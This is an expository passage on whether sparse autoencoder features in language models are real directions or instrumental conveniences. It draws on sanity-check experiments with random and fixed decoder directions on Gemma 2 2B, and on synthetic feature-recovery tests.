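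In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that different directions can be about equally useful. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B but forced each decoder direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These SAEs matched ordinary ones in how well a language model could describe their entries (0.88 compared with 0.90) and in a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan. Training could still shape these directions, though. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its start can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that start, which is closer than most of Liu and Han's ICA components came to any SAE direction.

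Fixing the directions completely is a stricter test. With fixed random decoder directions, the editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. When the encoder directions were fixed instead, about 30% of the entries still had descriptions that were more than 70% accurate. Good descriptions are weak evidence for the realist reading, since even random directions can have them.

Disagreement between methods does not refute realism either, because methods can disagree even when true directions exist. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known sparse features in 100 dimensions. When all the features were equally common, one type of SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while another recovered only three features, though it explained about two-thirds of the variance.

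Evidence for realism about features would be stronger if different indices, SAEs trained from different initializations, and new text datasets all yielded the same direction, and if that direction appeared during training but not in a network with random weights. Intervening along the direction should also have a specific effect that weakens as the intervention is tilted away from it. ICA directions for word embeddings match across seven languages, which is evidence of this kind, although it concerns shared structure in language more than the workings of any one network.

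The instrumentalist reading is better supported when repeated fits give different directions that predict and control the network equally well. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that SAEs can behave well without having reproducible features. The right reading may also differ between directions. The pair of directions that regulates Gemma's confidence has a tested role in the network, while an axis chosen by ICA within the circle of weekdays would depend on the sample.
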